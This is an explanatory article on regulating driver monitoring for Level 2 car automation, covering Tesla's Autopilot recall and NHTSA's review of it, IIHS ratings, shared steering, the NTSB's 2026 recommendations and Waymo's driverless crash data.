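The European Union has required some form of distraction warning in new car models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The rule applies whether the driver or the automation is steering. The United States has no equivalent requirement, so American buyers depend on what carmakers choose to install and on ratings by private organisations.

IIHS began rating the safeguards in Level 2 systems in March 2024. Its testers check whether a car detects when the driver's face or eyes turn away or the driver is holding a phone-shaped object. They also try to fool the check for hands on the wheel, for example by hanging a weight from it. In the first round, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

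These ratings are useful for exposing weak monitoring, but they have limits. The NTSB pointed out that IIHS and Consumer Reports, which also rates Level 2 systems, disagreed about some of the same cars. Both had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other carmakers' systems, but the two fatal crashes revealed weaknesses in its camera. A rating measures whether the car detects a tester misbehaving in a known way. It doesn't establish that owners of highly rated cars pay more attention or crash less.

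The two American organisations also do not test adaptive cruise control. Euro NCAP has done so since 2024, and its current tests include approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). That would be a good test of a design like Ford's, in which cruise control ignored stationary cars at highway speeds. A driver who has looked away benefits more from the car braking than from a warning two seconds sooner.

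### Tesla's recall

Unlike a chime, a lockout gives drivers a reason to respond, because they lose access to the automation after repeated lapses. Tesla's recall 23V-838, the largest attempt so far to make drivers supervise their cars, included a lockout.

NHTSA began presenting its concerns about Autopilot to Tesla on 16 October 2023, near the end of its investigation of 956 crashes. Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December and fixed them with a software update that didn't require a garage visit. Tesla said in its defect notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

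The table shows the five parts of the update, which NHTSA listed in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers think Autosteer is on when it is off | Optional setting: one pull of the stalk starts Autopilot, and overriding the steering also turns off cruise control | Off by default in cars already sold, and reversible |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works there |
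| Drivers look away as soon as it is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later altered the sensitivity |
| Drivers stop supervising | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements | Drivers who answer alerts can avoid it |
| Drivers miss alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The closer monitoring after activation was aimed at crashes like the one in Delray Beach, where the driver had switched on Autosteer about ten seconds before impact. The stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs would probably not have helped either Florida driver, because the trucks were supposed to give way. The NTSB had been asking Tesla since 2017 to stop Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, but Tesla did not do so.

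The suspension is lenient. A driver gets a strike for letting an alert escalate or for triggering too many alerts, and the car forces Autopilot off after three strikes. A suspension takes three or five of these forced disengagements, depending on whether the car can use its cabin camera, which means at least nine or 15 strikes. The suspension should deter drivers who ignore alerts completely, but it is less likely to affect drivers like those in the IIHS study, who answered alerts sooner as they got used to the system.

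By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure how many owners switched on the optional setting or whether drivers watched the road more.

NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough. On 25 April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to investigate whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in cars that already had the update and concerns raised by the agency's first tests of updated cars. It also cites other updates that Tesla had released outside the recall and that seemed to address the same problems, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads.

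By then, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident. NHTSA had based its earlier findings on the same three categories, so the update had not eliminated any of them.

In the earlier investigation, companies reported 216 such crashes in about a year, or 18 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall average between four and five a month. The lower number might reflect a real improvement, but it isn't good evidence of one, because NHTSA called its count preliminary, not every car got the update at once, and Tesla has often reported crashes months late.

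When NHTSA's engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the updated and older software in when warnings to the driver began. They also found that a driver could turn off the optional setting while driving.

NHTSA needs to know how far people drive with Autopilot to judge the update. It asked Tesla for monthly mileage with and without the system before the recall, and weekly mileage afterwards, separating cars with the update from those without it. It also asked for counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions. If Tesla answered honestly and completely, the agency could calculate the crash rates that outside researchers can't. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

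After releasing the recall update, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation and the period over which the car samples the driver's behaviour. NHTSA did not specify in its letter whether these changes made the check stricter or more lenient.

The query also excludes Full Self-Driving (FSD), where the direction of change is clearer. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the newest version would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. His remark doesn't establish how the software behaves. But if the car does allow this, it permits the kind of distraction that monitoring is supposed to prevent, and a driver could reasonably take the absence of an alert as approval.

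### Steering that drivers share with the car

All the measures so far detect inattention after it has begun. Another approach is to give drivers enough to do that they are less likely to stop paying attention. With shared steering, also called cooperative steering, drivers can make small corrections without switching the system off. Engineers achieve this by lowering the force drivers need to apply before the automation yields.

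The drawback is that the car keeps less precisely to the middle of its lane. The NTSB cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), which found that this makes drivers more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. It also cites research by Reagan and colleagues in which later versions of one carmaker's system led to considerably more eating, phone use and other distractions than earlier versions. The later versions steered for longer without interruption. If both results hold up, drivers are least likely to supervise the smoothest lane centring.

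Shared steering only helps if the driver is holding the wheel. BlueCruise allowed shared steering, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. Carmakers that advertise hands-free driving therefore give up most of the benefit. The Swedish experiments are another reason not to expect too much, since drivers with their hands on the wheel hit the obstacle about as often as those without. However, the Volvo used in those experiments did not require drivers to help steer, so the results do not rule out a benefit from helping.

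How a system behaves may also affect what owners think it is. In an IIHS survey of owners of three carmakers' Level 2 systems, cited by the NTSB, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent for one system to 52 percent for another. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things unrelated to driving. Some of this gap could come from marketing or from differences in who buys each car, rather than from design.

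### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

The NTSB now favours designs that keep drivers engaged, rather than warnings alone. In March 2026 it made six new recommendations. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering how to keep drivers engaged by design, which safety features must be on whenever the automation is, and how fast a car may go while using it. The Board called BlueCruise's 113 mph limit in hands-required mode clearly excessive.

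Of the three recommendations to NHTSA, two concern recording and reporting crashes, and the third would require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. The car would have to warn about short glances away from the road that add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and give alerts early enough to limit time spent looking away.

The Board asked Ford for the same improvements to its monitoring. It also asked Ford to stop drivers from switching off AEB while BlueCruise is on, and to set sensible limits on how far the car can exceed the speed limit. Both requests cover only new vehicles. Tesla's recall used a software update to change the monitoring rules in about two million existing cars, so the Board could have asked Ford to look at the cars already on the road.

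Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. In 2020, the NTSB had asked NHTSA and SAE to develop a monitoring standard together. SAE never replied, and NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that it had enough expertise to develop a standard on its own, and it presented early research results that November. The NTSB closed the 2020 requests in 2026 and replaced them with the new one.

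It also repeated an older recommendation that all new cars be able to detect an impaired driver. NHTSA has missed Congress's deadline for a rule on this technology. The technology could have mattered more for the Philadelphia driver than any change to the gaze timer, since a car that detected she was drunk could have prevented her from driving or limited its speed.

### Removing the supervisor

A driverless car avoids the problem of inattentive supervisors because no one on board has to supervise it, so a passenger who trusts the car too much doesn't make it less safe. Whether this is a good remedy depends on how well the car drives.

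The best evidence comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared crash rates on the company's driverless trips up to January 2025 with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's rates were significantly lower for crashes that caused a reported injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Those causing an injury were 96 percent less frequent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent.

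The difference is large, and the crash data came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. But the researchers work for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage. The human figures also have to be adjusted for crashes nobody reported to the police, which involves some guesswork. The distance is too short to compare deaths. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving.

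The comparison is also with human drivers in general, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it doesn't directly show that a driverless Waymo is safer than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver, or than a test car with two operators and live monitoring. The result doesn't carry over to other companies' cars either. Tesla also runs robotaxis with no staff on board, but its mileage and crash data don't yet allow a similar comparison.

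Removing the supervisor also removes the person who could correct the car's mistakes. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the rules around school buses, and the company issued a software fix in November 2025. NHTSA later opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles and said most of the incidents happened after the fix, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*. An attentive safety operator could have stopped for the buses. In a driverless fleet, the same error can recur in every car until engineers correct the software.

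Driverless services still need people, who now work remotely. Waymo's staff offer suggestions that the car may or may not follow, while Tesla's operators sometimes drive the car themselves. Staff who deal with many cars that nearly always drive well could become complacent, as Uber's operators did, and they see less of the road than someone in the car. But if the car stops safely before alerting them, they have more time than a Level 2 driver to understand the situation.

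With Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature, an owner outside the car uses a phone to move it around a parking area and must watch it continuously. NHTSA investigated the feature in about 2.59 million cars after reports that they had hit parked cars, garage doors and gates. Many of these crashes happened early in a session, when visibility or awareness of the surroundings was limited, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. No one was hurt, and the agency closed the case in April 2026, citing the low frequency and severity of the incidents and Tesla's fixes. Tesla's updates improved how the car detected obstacles, gates and blocked cameras, so it relied less on the owner to notice them.
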